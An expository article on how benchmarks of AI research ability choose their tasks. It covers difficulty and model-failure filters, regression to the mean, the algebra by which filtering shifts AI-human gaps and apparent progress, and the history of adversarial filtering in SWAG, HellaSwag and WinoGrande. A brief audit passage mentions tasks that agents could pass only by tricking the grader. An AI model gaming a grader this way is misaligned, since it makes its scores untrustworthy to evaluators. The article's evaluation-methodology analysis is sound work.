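# Difficulty filtering and adversarial task selection in evaluations of AI research ability

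## How evaluations of AI research ability choose their tasks

Evaluations of AI research ability test how well AI agents do machine learning research. An agent is a language model with tools for writing files and running programs. In a typical evaluation, the agent receives a research problem, starting code, a computer with a graphics processor (GPU) for training models, and a time limit. A grading program scores the agent's work, and the evaluators compare the score with a baseline, such as the score of a published method or of human experts on the same problem. The results can help developers judge how much a model could do on its own, a use that *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proposed for its suite of data-science competitions.

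*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines a task as a starter repository (a folder of code and data), a written description of the goal, and a grader, with optional limits on time and money. In one task, the agent looks for a better way to split materials-science text into the units a language model reads. The repository holds the data loaders and some existing methods, the description sets the goal of raising accuracy on 12 sub-tasks, and the agent has 12 hours and $10 of model use. The builders took the problem from a conference paper and withheld that paper's method. They divide the agent's score by the score of that method, so 1.0 means the agent matched the paper.

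*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter bar. It also deletes a paper's contribution from the paper's code and gives the agent five hours to rebuild it. A run passes only if the result meets a threshold, derived from the original authors' code, on every metric and every hidden test workload. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 12 agents, passed 58% of its runs, and on 16 of the 48 tasks, every agent failed every run. Both figures depend on which 48 tasks were chosen, and builders rarely choose tasks at random.

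### From candidate pool to published suite

The candidate pool is all the tasks that a benchmark's builders wrote or collected before removing any. Builders may remove tasks at several stages, usually filtering by subject first. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) introduces *AGENT4SCI*, a suite that draws on published benchmarks in the natural sciences. The suite's selection procedure admitted 10 of 497 candidates from one track of a large machine learning conference. This 98% rejection rate partly reflects the first stage, which discards every benchmark about generic AI or computer systems, regardless of quality.

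Benchmark builders also select tasks on practical grounds. *NatureBench* (2026) narrows about 5,500 papers in Nature-family journals to 90 tasks. Each paper must contain a machine learning problem that the builders can extract, a metric that a program can compute without human judgement, and complete public data of no more than 50 gigabytes. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 conference papers and used an automated screen to remove surveys, theory, papers without public code or data, and work too large for a single mid-sized GPU. They then chose five of the remaining 90 papers by hand.

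A task that passes these filters still needs a working grader. Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Serve*, a suite of tasks about the software that runs AI models for users. They kept 203 of 786 source records, turned these into 156 task candidates, and admitted 53. To check the grader, they require every test of the new behaviour to fail on the unchanged code and every test to pass once the known reference solution is applied. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparable check for research tasks. It re-implements existing human methods inside the task and sends the set-up back for revision if those methods do not reproduce their published results.

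Quality filters remove tasks whose scores would mean little no matter who attempted them, while difficulty filters remove tasks because of who solves them. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a suite of general agent tasks, has a separate filter for each purpose. Its feasibility filter removes tasks that have no reliable scorer, and its difficulty filter removes single-step tasks that one model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved in all three of its trials. The difficulty filter is a model-failure filter, meaning that it keeps a task only if chosen AI models fail it or score low on it. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) also uses both kinds. Reviewers first read transcripts of agents' attempts to find shortcuts and ambiguous instructions, and send faulty tasks back for redesign. They then discard any category in which every agent passed every task.

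Human experts can also fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that skilled professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at its longer tasks. An expert-success filter keeps a task, or a human attempt, only if the expert succeeded. METR, the research organisation behind the study, explained in a later note that it excluded failed attempts when estimating how long tasks take, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

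In practice the line between quality and difficulty blurs, because a pass rate responds to both. The best evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 3, a suite of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, went through its production record, including 555 submissions that never entered the suite. The most common reason for rejection was insufficient difficulty, and agents passed those tasks 64% of the time on average. Ambiguous tasks had a mean pass rate of 17% and broken or erratic ones 18%, about what one would expect of tasks that are really hard. (A language model assigned the reasons from the review threads in a single pass, so the categories are rough.)

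No agent honestly passed 125 of the tasks that received scores. In 78 of these, the audit found a working reference solution and no visible fault. The reference solution itself failed in 14, infrastructure faults were the main problem in 8, and 4 could be passed only by tricking the grader. For the remaining 21, the record held too little evidence that a solution existed. The evidence is also limited for 53 of the 78, where it rests on one successful run of the reference solution.

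Dropping tasks that no model solves removes faulty tasks but also the hardest sound ones, while selecting tasks that models fail keeps both kinds. A task that every agent passes may be easy, or its answer may have leaked into the agent's workspace.

A check meant only to ensure quality can also select on difficulty. For *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave human workers 15 to 20 minutes per repository to install the software, find the data and start a training run. Of about 380 candidates, 48 remained. The check removes research code that does not run, but it probably also favours tidy, familiar projects, which agents may handle best.

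### Why builders filter

The most obvious reason to limit an evaluation's tasks is cost. According to Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 evaluating agents on nine benchmarks, with only one run per configuration. Research tasks add the cost of training models. Running all 140 tasks of MLS-Bench takes 704.7 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, so Lyu and colleagues also offer a 30-task version that takes 99.2 hours. They chose its tasks to cover every research area and to remain challenging. The subset also uses less compute per task, about 3.3 GPU-hours against 5.0, so compute and difficulty both shaped the selection. *FML-bench* (2026) requires each validation run to finish within 40 minutes on one GPU, which keeps a full agent run of 100 steps to a few days.

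Expert time costs even more. The human attempts in METR's study add up to 2,529 hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of skill at designing experiments, puts the average cost of an expert run at $9,123, compared with $282 for the best model. Benchmark builders who pay this much want every task to be informative.

Evaluators learn almost nothing about which agent is better from a task that every agent solves or that none does. The reasoning comes from item response models, statistical models that place the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks on one scale. If the probability p that an agent solves a task rises with ability along an S-shaped logistic curve, a small gain in ability raises p by about p(1 − p) times the gain. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, less than 0.05 when p is 0.95, and zero when p is 0 or 1. It is also the Fisher information, a standard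 measure of how much one result reveals about ability.

Ndzomga tested a selection rule based on this, which runs new agents only on tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. The rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking of agents. In tests of reduced task sets, the best selections had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full benchmark. Full-benchmark scores predicted by regression from subset scores were much less stable. The share of variance they explained fell from 0.90 to 0.54 under the least favourable split of the agents. A selection that ranks agents well can therefore give inaccurate estimates of the gaps between their scores.

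Benchmark developers also choose tasks with future models in mind. According to the METR note, most developers, including METR, mainly make tasks that current models cannot do but might manage in one or two years, and this may introduce selection bias even when they try to make each task equally fair to people and machines. This selection leaves no rejected tasks behind because it happens before anyone writes the candidate tasks.

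### How a filter moves the gap and the jump

Most claims that people draw from these suites depend on two quantities, the AI–human gap and the apparent jump. The human baseline is the score or completion time of human experts on the same tasks. The AI–human gap is the human baseline score minus the AI score on those tasks, so a positive gap means that the experts did better. The apparent jump is the rise in score between an earlier and a later model on a given set of tasks. Both the gap and the jump are averages over the tasks that remain after filtering, and a little algebra gives the exact effect of a filter on them.

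Write g for the gap on a single task, and let K equal 1 if the builders keep the task and 0 if they drop it. E stands for the average over the whole candidate pool, and P(kept) for the share of the pool that they keep, which is also the average of K. In the product gK every dropped task contributes zero, so

E[gK] = P(kept) × E[g | kept],

where E[g | kept] is the mean gap among the kept tasks. The covariance of two quantities, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

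Cov(g, K) = E[gK] − E[g] × P(kept).

Putting the first line into the second gives Cov(g, K) = P(kept) × (E[g | kept] − E[g]), and dividing by P(kept) yields

**E[g | kept] − E[g] = Cov(g, kept) / P(kept).**

The left side is the distortion, which is the mean gap among kept tasks minus the mean gap in the pool. The identity holds for any distribution of scores and any reason the builders had for dropping a task.

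Four invented tasks illustrate this. Each score ranges from 0 to 1 and is an average over many attempts, so luck has little effect on it.

| Task | Human experts | Earlier model | Gap | Later model | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

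Suppose the builders keep only tasks on which the earlier model scores below 0.5. C and D remain, and the mean gap rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The identity gives the same rise of 0.15, since E[gK] is (0.3 + 0.4)/4 = 0.175, the covariance is 0.175 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.075, and 0.075/0.5 = 0.15. The same algebra holds with the jump in place of the gap. On C and D the later model appears to gain 0.30, compared with 0.20 in the pool, even though neither the models nor the experts have changed.

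Suppose instead that B and C need more GPU memory than the builders have. A and D remain, with a mean gap of 0.20, the same as the pool's. The covariance is zero, so the filter doesn't distort the mean gap even though it removes half the tasks. It does lower the jump from 0.20 to 0.15, so a filter can distort one quantity without distorting the other. Dropping tasks at random distorts neither on average. For example, the six possible pairs have mean gaps from 0.05 to 0.35, which average 0.20. A single random draw can still be far from the pool's value because the suite is small.

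A quality filter can also distort the comparison. If A and B are the only two tasks that a worker can get running in 15 minutes, a check for working code would leave a mean gap of 0.05 and make the earlier model look almost as good as the experts.

The distortion a filter can cause depends partly on the share of tasks it removes. With the covariance rewritten as a correlation, the distortion equals the correlation between a task's gap and whether the task is kept, times the standard deviation of the gap, times √((1 − P(kept))/P(kept)). Williams and colleagues kept 53 of 156 candidates, which makes the last factor about 1.4. Keeping a tenth would make it 3. A correlation of 0.1 would then move the mean gap by 0.14 standard deviations in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

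These sums require a gap for every task in the pool, including the dropped ones. The 156 candidates of SWE-Serve came with instructions, tests and a reference solution, so agents and experts could in principle attempt all of them. Most of the 5,500 journal papers behind NatureBench never became tasks, so they have no gap to average. Filtering by subject at that stage determines what kind of research the suite covers. The identity applies only once the candidates are tasks that both a person and a model could attempt.

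## What happens when tasks that current models solve are removed

A model-failure filter usually uses only one or a few runs per task. An agent that solves a task half the time will fail a single run half the time, so builders who keep the failed tasks get some that are hard and some on which the agent was unlucky. Unlike the four-task example above, the larger invented example below accounts for luck. Each decimal is the probability that one attempt succeeds.

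| Group | Tasks in pool | Current model | Later model | Human experts | Tasks left after one filter run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 15 |
| Hard | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 27 |
| All | 100 | 54% | 68% | 77% | 46 |

The builders run the current model, called the filter model, once on each task and drop every task it solves. On average it fails 4 of the 40 easy tasks, 15 of the 30 middle ones and 27 of the 30 hard ones, so about 46 tasks remain. If the builders repeated the exercise, this count would vary with a standard deviation of 3.7. Easy tasks fall from 40% of the original pool to 9% of the filtered suite, and hard tasks rise from 30% to 59%.

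The current model's recorded score on the 46 remaining tasks is 0%, because the builders kept only the tasks it failed. In a fresh run, independent of the one used for filtering, the model solves on average 3.6 of the 4 easy tasks, 7.5 of the 15 middle ones and 2.7 of the 27 hard ones, for a total of 13.8 out of 46, or 30%.

Human experts score 77% on the pool and 64% on the survivors. The AI–human gap is 23 points on the pool, 34 points on the survivors with fresh runs, and 64 points if the builders report the recorded zero. The gap rises from 23 to 34 points because the surviving tasks are harder, so this increase would persist in new runs. The rise from 34 to 64 comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. Only the model's score regresses, because the experts' results played no part in the selection.

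Both parts have a simple formula. Let p be the current model's chance of solving a task and h the experts' chance, and let E again stand for the average over the pool. A task survives one filter run with probability 1 − p, so the model's fresh score on the survivors is

E[p(1 − p)] / (1 − E[p]) = 0.138 / 0.46 = 0.30.

Because the recorded score is zero, the fresh score equals the size of the regression to the mean. Its numerator contains p(1 − p), which also measures how much a task reveals about ability. The result of a single filter run therefore depends most on luck for the tasks that best separate models. If every p were 0 or 1, the fresh score would be zero and the recorded score would be accurate.

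For the part due to difficulty, the covariance identity from the previous section applies with g = h − p and an average K of 1 − p on each task. The covariance of h − p with 1 − p equals Var(p) − Cov(h, p), where Var(p) is the variance of the model's success probability across tasks. The change in the gap is

**(Var(p) − Cov(h, p)) / (1 − E[p])** = (0.1104 − 0.0612) / 0.46 = 0.107,

which is the 11-point rise from 23 to 34.

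### How much luck enters real filters

The clearest test of a filter is to rerun its models on the finished suite. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for a 2,500-question academic exam written by nearly 1,000 experts. The filter models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more for text-only questions. A question with a short exact answer could be kept only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could be kept if one model got it right. When rerun on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these non-zero scores to noise in how models generate answers.

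These scores are much lower than the 30% in the invented example, likely because at least four models had to fail each question and most questions were probably far too hard for all of them. Even a small effect matters when scores are this low. A successor that scored 13% would appear to gain 13 points over a recorded zero but only 5 points over o1's fresh score. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

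Luck also enters when contributors can revise a question and try again. The exam's website logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 of them, which went on to human review. When a model reached a right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change details such as the number of answer options. In the 100-task example, suppose that authors may submit up to five equally hard versions of each task and keep the first that the model fails. An easy task now passes the filter with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, instead of 10%. About 75 tasks remain, and the model's score on them rises from a recorded zero to 43% in fresh runs.

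Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured regression to the mean directly in agent runs. They reanalysed SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Most combinations of agent and task have at most three runs with skills and three without. For each of 1,202 combinations, they set aside one run with skills and one without, made their selections using the remaining runs, and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits.

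They first selected combinations in which the agent scored at least 0.8 without skills. In the runs used for selection, skills appeared to lower these agents' scores by 16.1 points. In the runs set aside, the drop was 0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. When they instead selected combinations in which skills appeared to do harm, the apparent loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9. The remaining loss is statistically distinct from zero, so some of the harm was real, but much of the apparent loss was due to chance. A model-failure filter selects on low scores rather than high ones, so the same selection effect applies in the opposite direction.

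Zhang and Long also tested a rule that loads skills only where an agent scored below 0.8 without them. On the recorded runs, the rule beat always loading skills by 2.9 points. It still appeared to gain 4.5 points after the researchers shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills" so that skills could have no effect. On the runs set aside, it gained 0.1 points. To explain the apparent gain, they give the example of an agent with a true success rate of 0.7, which passes all three of its runs 34% of the time. The rule then credits the agent with 1.0 instead of 0.7, so noise alone adds about 10 points on average. Benchmark builders make the opposite error when they remove the tasks a filter model solved and treat its true success rate on the rest as zero.

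Graders often score research tasks on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an agent's true average on each task is 0.5, where 1.0 matches a published method, and single runs are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2. If builders run the agent once on each task and keep only the tasks where it scores below 0.5, the recorded scores on those tasks will average 0.34, while new runs on the same tasks will average 0.5.

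### More runs per task

Builders can run the filter model several times on each task, and the effect of filtering depends on the rule they use to drop tasks. The table compares a strict rule, which drops a task if any run succeeds, with a lenient rule, which drops a task only if every run succeeds. All scores are percentages, and the last three columns come from fresh runs.

| Rule | Tasks left | Current model, recorded | Current model, fresh | Human experts | Later model |
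|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 54 | 54 | 77 | 68 |
| One run | 46 | 0 | 30 | 64 | 49 |
| Three runs, strict | 26 | 0 | 16 | 54 | 36 |
| Three runs, lenient | 67 | 31 | 39 | 69 | 56 |

Under the strict rule, using three runs reduces regression to the mean from 30 points to 16. Few tasks survive by luck, but the survivors are harder, so the gap in fresh runs rises from 34 points to 38. With ten runs, nearly every survivor comes from the hard group, the model scores 10% in fresh runs, and the gap reaches 40 points. Extra runs under this rule therefore make the recorded zero more accurate, but they also make the suite less like the pool.

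The lenient rule distorts both quantities less. In the example, the gap in fresh runs is 30 points, and regression to the mean adds only 7 more if the builders report the recorded scores. However, the suite is larger and still contains about 11 easy tasks. OmniStepBench uses a lenient filter of this kind.

Luck also averages out when builders accept or reject whole groups of questions. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) wrote 23 reasoning tasks for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, nearly all with 200 questions each, and made each task harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on it. At 70%, chance moves an average over 200 independent questions by about 3 points either way, far less than it moves the result on one question. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a suite of accounting tasks for agents, also selected by group. It started with 599 candidate tasks arranged in simulated workplaces and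 kept the 10 workplaces with the lowest average scores on their 16 hardest tasks. Averaging limits the effect of luck, although choosing the 16 hardest tasks by score would bring some of it back. The group's real difficulty still changes the gap as before.

Measuring the selected problems a second time removes the remaining luck. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of whether models improve by training on their own output, ran a model eight times on each of 10,999 mathematics problems and found 1,611 with a success rate between 25% and 75%. It kept the 1,163 closest to the middle of that range and ran the model 128 more times on each. The average success rate was 52.2% in the runs used for selection and 55.2% in the new ones. The shift is small because the study used eight runs and excluded problems at both extremes. The study used the second measurement as the baseline for all later comparisons,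 so luck in the first could not create a false gain.

### Several filter models, and rivals

Filtering with a second model is like running the first model again if the same tasks are easy and hard for both. Difficulty carries over between models to a considerable degree. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which tests how well models judge the actions of agents, used three small models to sort examples into easy, medium and hard. The average accuracy of other models also fell from easy to medium to hard.

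The overlap is incomplete, however, and a rival model can score higher on the remaining tasks as a result. Suppose that a rival company's model also solves 40 tasks of the pool with probability 0.9, 30 with 0.5 and 30 with 0.1, but ten of its easy tasks are hard for the filter model and ten of its hard tasks are easy for the filter model. Both models score 54% on the full pool. On the 46 tasks that survive filtering, the filter model scores 30% in fresh runs and the rival 44%. A reader who took the rival for a newer model would see a 14-point improvement, even though the two models do equally well on the full pool. The apparent improvement would be 44 points if the rival's score were compared with the filter model's recorded score of zero.

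A rival with exactly the same strengths as the filter model would score 30%, the same as the filter model scores on fresh runs. The 14-point lead comes entirely from the difference in strengths, so running the filter model again will not remove it. If the builders run both models once and drop every task that either solves, about 26 tasks remain and the models tie again, at 25% each. Any third model with different strengths still has an advantage over both.

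OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduces FrontierScience, a benchmark of expert-written science questions. While creating it, OpenAI discarded some tasks that its internal models got right, so it expects the benchmark to be somewhat biased against those models. GPT-5.2 still scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions, against 76% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-5.2 shares the internal models' strengths, its lead would have been larger on the unfiltered questions. The published scores exclude the discarded tasks, so they can't be used to calculate how much larger.

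*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents answer questions from large archives of workplace documents. The builders used a lenient filter, dropping only the tasks that GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models all solved. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which was not used in the filter, leads with 59.4%, and GPT-5.5 follows with 54.7%. Their strengths differ widely by archive. Gemini scores 72% to GPT-5.5's 38% in the business archive, while GPT-5.5 leads by 63% to 51% in the legal one. When model families differ this much, a filter favours models that were not used in it. This doesn't guarantee them a lead, since GLM-5.1 was not used in the filter either and scores 50.0%, below GPT-5.5. Gemini's overall lead of 4.7 points may reflect the filter, greater ability or both.

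Removing the tasks that a filter model solves can disadvantage related models as much as the filter model itself. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that a language model's rank never improved when the filter model shared its pretrained base. *APEX-Accounting* uses Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as filter models so that the disadvantage doesn't fall entirely on one of these three families, though a model from a fourth company may still benefit.

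### How the filter changes the apparent jump

In the 100-task example, the later model scores 68% on the pool, 14 points above the current model. On the survivors it scores 49%, which is 19 points above the current model's fresh runs and 49 points above the recorded zero. The filter also distorts how much of the gap the later model appears to close. On the pool, the gap falls from 23 points to 9, a 61% reduction. If the builders publish the recorded zero, the gap on the survivors falls from 64 points to 15, and the later model appears to close 76% of it.

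The 5-point rise from 14 to 19 would recur however many times the evaluation was rerun. Ndzomga describes it as a mismatch of scale, meaning that scores on a subset follow scores on the full benchmark once they are multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. The multiplier here is 19/14, or about 1.36.

The formula for the change in the gap also gives the change in the jump if we replace the experts' success probability with the later model's, q. The jump grows if Cov(q, p) is smaller than Var(p), which means that the later model improves most on tasks the current model tends to fail. This is common because of the shape of the curve that links ability to success.

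In an item response model, ability acts on the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. Raising the log-odds by one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. This raises a model's success rate from 5% to 12.5% on a hard task, from 50% to 73% on a medium one, and from 95% to 98% on an easy one. The same improvement in ability therefore adds 7.5, 23 or 3 percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the task. The largest possible gain from one unit is about 24 points, from 38% to 62%.

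Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the curve to whole benchmarks. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, C the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The steepness depends on how widely the difficulties of a benchmark's tasks are spread.

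Filtering tasks by difficulty changes how quickly scores rise as models improve, as well as how hard the suite is. Suppose task difficulties are spread evenly over 8 log-odds units. A one-unit improvement then raises the average score of a model in the middle of the range by about 12 points. If the builders remove the easy tasks because models already solve them and the hardest because they are impractical, leaving only tasks of about equal difficulty, the same improvement raises the score by as much as 24 points, twice as much. Models will also reach the narrower suite's ceiling sooner.

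The filter can exaggerate progress or hide it, depending on where the surviving tasks sit on the curve. Suppose the later model improved by one log-odds unit on all 100 tasks, instead of having the probabilities in the table. It would gain 13.3 points on the full pool. On the survivors of one filter run, it would gain 15.8 points, because the filter has removed most of the tasks that were near their ceiling. After ten strict filter runs, the gain would fall to 13.2 points, because almost every survivor starts at 10%, where the curve is flatter. If the survivors all started at 1%, the same improvement would add 1.7 points.

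Steady progress on tasks far above current ability can therefore look like a long period without progress followed by a sudden jump. If a model scores 0.1% on a suite of equally hard tasks and each new model improves by two log-odds units, the scores are 0.1%, 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and 96%. The rate of improvement is constant, but the gain in score grows from less than one percentage point for the second model to 46 points for the fifth.

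Ho and colleagues note that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. They also suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because most of the scores fall on the flat lower end of the curve. Epoch AI, the research group where several of them work, adds that models improve so quickly that they spend little time in the middle of the curve, where scores are informative.

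Filtering doesn't guarantee that tasks land in that middle band. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), a suite of 105 office and computer tasks, selected its tasks under a more permissive pass rule than the published one. Under the published rule, all 13 ranked models pass 19 of the tasks and all fail another 27, so any difference in pass rate between two of these models comes from the other 59. If all 13 models improved, their pass rates on the 27 failed tasks might stay at zero for some time.

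The best argument for removing solved tasks is that a suite measures models less precisely as they come close to solving all of it. According to METR, Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take people about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Intervals for earlier models spanned a factor of about two in each direction. Builders who replace solved tasks with harder ones can measure the next model more precisely, but they can't compare its gain on the new suite with gains on the old one unless they put both on a common scale or reweight the tasks.

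An apparent jump can also be larger because a stronger model passes the surviving tasks through a shortcut that the filter model couldn't use. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions that its builders filtered until one model could no longer guess the answers from the options alone. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of them correctly when it saw only the options. Part of a later model's gain on such a set may therefore reflect better guessing rather than a better grasp of law.

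The later model may also have been lucky. People often compare an earlier model with whichever new one tops a leaderboard, and the top score is more likely than others to contain good luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this winner's curse for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, using a snapshot of 173 models. They estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is about 0.9 points too high. During 2025 the record on that benchmark rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. This bias is far smaller than the 30 points in the example because a leaderboard score averages over 500 tasks, while a one-run filter uses a single result for each task. The two errors add up when someone compares a lucky new leader with a filter model's recorded score of zero.

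### When the filter shrinks the gap

Removing solved tasks usually widens the gap, but it can also shrink it. According to the formula, the gap in fresh runs shrinks when Cov(h, p) exceeds Var(p). This is the same as saying that a line fitted to the tasks, with the model's success on the horizontal axis and the experts' on the vertical, has a slope above 1. The experts' success then falls faster than the model's as tasks get harder for the model. In the original example the slope is 0.55, so the gap widens.

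Suppose instead that the experts' success rates are 1.0 on the easy group, 0.7 on the middle one and 0.1 on the hard one. They score 64% on the pool, 10 points above the current model. On the tasks that survive one filter run, they score 37% and the model scores 30% in fresh runs, so the gap falls to 7 points. A report that used the model's recorded score of zero from the filter run would show a gap of 37 points. Research tasks could follow this pattern if the hard ones require an expert to search through hundreds of configurations in a few hours, or to know several distant fields. Models fail such tasks often enough for the tasks to survive the filter, and people fail them even more often.

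Broken tasks, such as those with a wrong reference answer, also survive every model-failure filter. They shrink the gap in a similar way, because experts and models both score zero on them. If the pool contains 5 broken tasks and 100 sound ones, the broken tasks make up 5% of the pool, 10% of the survivors of one filter run and 16% after three strict runs. After one filter run, they reduce the gap in fresh runs from 34 points to 30, and the later model's jump from 19 points to 17.

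The effect reverses if the builders use the reference answer as the human score instead of testing human experts. Each broken task then counts as a human success and a model failure, which is the largest gap a task can have. In the example, the 5 broken tasks would raise the gap in fresh runs from 34 points to 40.

Humanity's Last Exam shows how common such errors can be. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, even after two rounds of audits and corrections. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning in physics, closely examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and tested eight models on both versions. The models gained 30 to 40 points on the items that had been wrong and 7 to 10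 points on the exam as a whole. A reader who compared the original scores with a perfect human score would have counted those points as part of the gap between models and experts.

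## What adversarially filtered language benchmarks showed

Adversarial filtering builds a test set from items that a particular model gets wrong, often over repeated rounds. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers applied it to language benchmarks with tens of thousands of short questions. With that many short questions, they could filter the same set with several models and compare the results. Doing this with research tasks that take hours each would cost far too much.

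### SWAG and HellaSwag

People who write wrong answers for multiple-choice questions tend to leave clues in their style, and a model can learn to find the right answer from those clues alone. To avoid this, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, had a program write the wrong answers. The benchmark has 113,000 questions about how a video caption continues. In one of them a woman sits down at a piano on a stage, and in the right ending she sets her fingers on the keys. The builders chose the wrong endings in five steps:

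1. A language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, and the builders provisionally assign nine of them to the question.
2. The builders split the questions at random and train a filter model on 80% of them to tell true endings from generated ones.
3. On the other 20%, they look for wrong endings that the filter model rates below the true one. They swap two of these per question for unused endings that the model finds more plausible.
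4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new random split until the filter model's accuracy stops falling.
5. Human workers see the true ending among five generated ones. A question stays if the worker ranks the true ending first or second, and the builders discard any generated ending that the worker ranked best or called gibberish.

The filter model combined four small classifiers that looked only at style, such as sentence length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance during filtering. The best model at release, which had no part in the filtering, scored 59.2% on the finished benchmark, where guessing gives 25%. On a sample of 100 questions, a majority vote of five people scored 88% and a single person scored 82.8%, so the model trailed the group by about 29 points and the individual by about 24.

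Within months BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on Wikipedia and books, passed 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag*. BERT scored 86.7% on the full questions and 74.8% when it saw only the four endings, without the caption. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on the full questions. Earlier models had scored about 43% from the endings alone, so BERT improved on them by about 32 points without the caption, compared with about 27 on the full questions. Much of the apparent improvement came from recognising machine-written text better.

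Filtering with a stronger model could not have made the original wrong endings hard to spot. When the researchers reran the procedure on them with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the filter model, its accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because the program that wrote them produced text too unlike human writing. When OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the wrong endings instead, BERT-Large's accuracy fell below 30%.

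HellaSwag uses these better endings. It has 70,000 questions based on video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, with BERT-Large as the filter model. Humans scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. The model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored 33.3% on HellaSwag. BERT-Large still came first among the models tested, ahead of GPT at 41.7%, even though it was the filter model.

Selecting for items that humans could answer widened the gap between humans and models further. On the video captions, humans at first agreed with the official answer only 60% of the time. Over several rounds, workers rated the endings, and the builders replaced the machine-written ones that workers found realistic with newly generated ones. The builders then kept the 25,000 captions on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94% and BERT-Large's rose from 25.5% to 51.7%, so the gap grew from about 35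 points to 42.

Scores depended heavily on the strength of the filter model. On WikiHow questions that no human had yet checked, BERT-Large scored about 41% when it did the filtering itself. It scored 63%, 22 points higher, when the filter was BERT-Base, a model from the same family with a third of the parameters.

Zellers and colleagues also estimated how much computing it would take to reach human accuracy on HellaSwag. They extended a straight line through the scores of existing models and got a billion GPU-hours, assuming no better algorithms. This was probably an overestimate, because the models scored between 31% and 47%, below the midpoint between guessing and human accuracy, where an S-shaped curve is still getting steeper.

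HellaSwag stayed in use for much longer than SWAG. According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), developers reported HellaSwag scores for GPT-4 in 2023 and for Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 in 2025. This continued use is weak evidence that the benchmark remained hard, since developers keep reporting familiar benchmarks for comparison.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

A Winograd schema is a question about what a pronoun refers to. In a well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader must decide what "it" refers to. A twin question changes "large" to "small", which reverses the answer. Models had reached about 90% accuracy on variants of the original 273 questions, so Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) collected far more questions from paid online workers for *WinoGrande* and filtered them with a new algorithm, AFLite.

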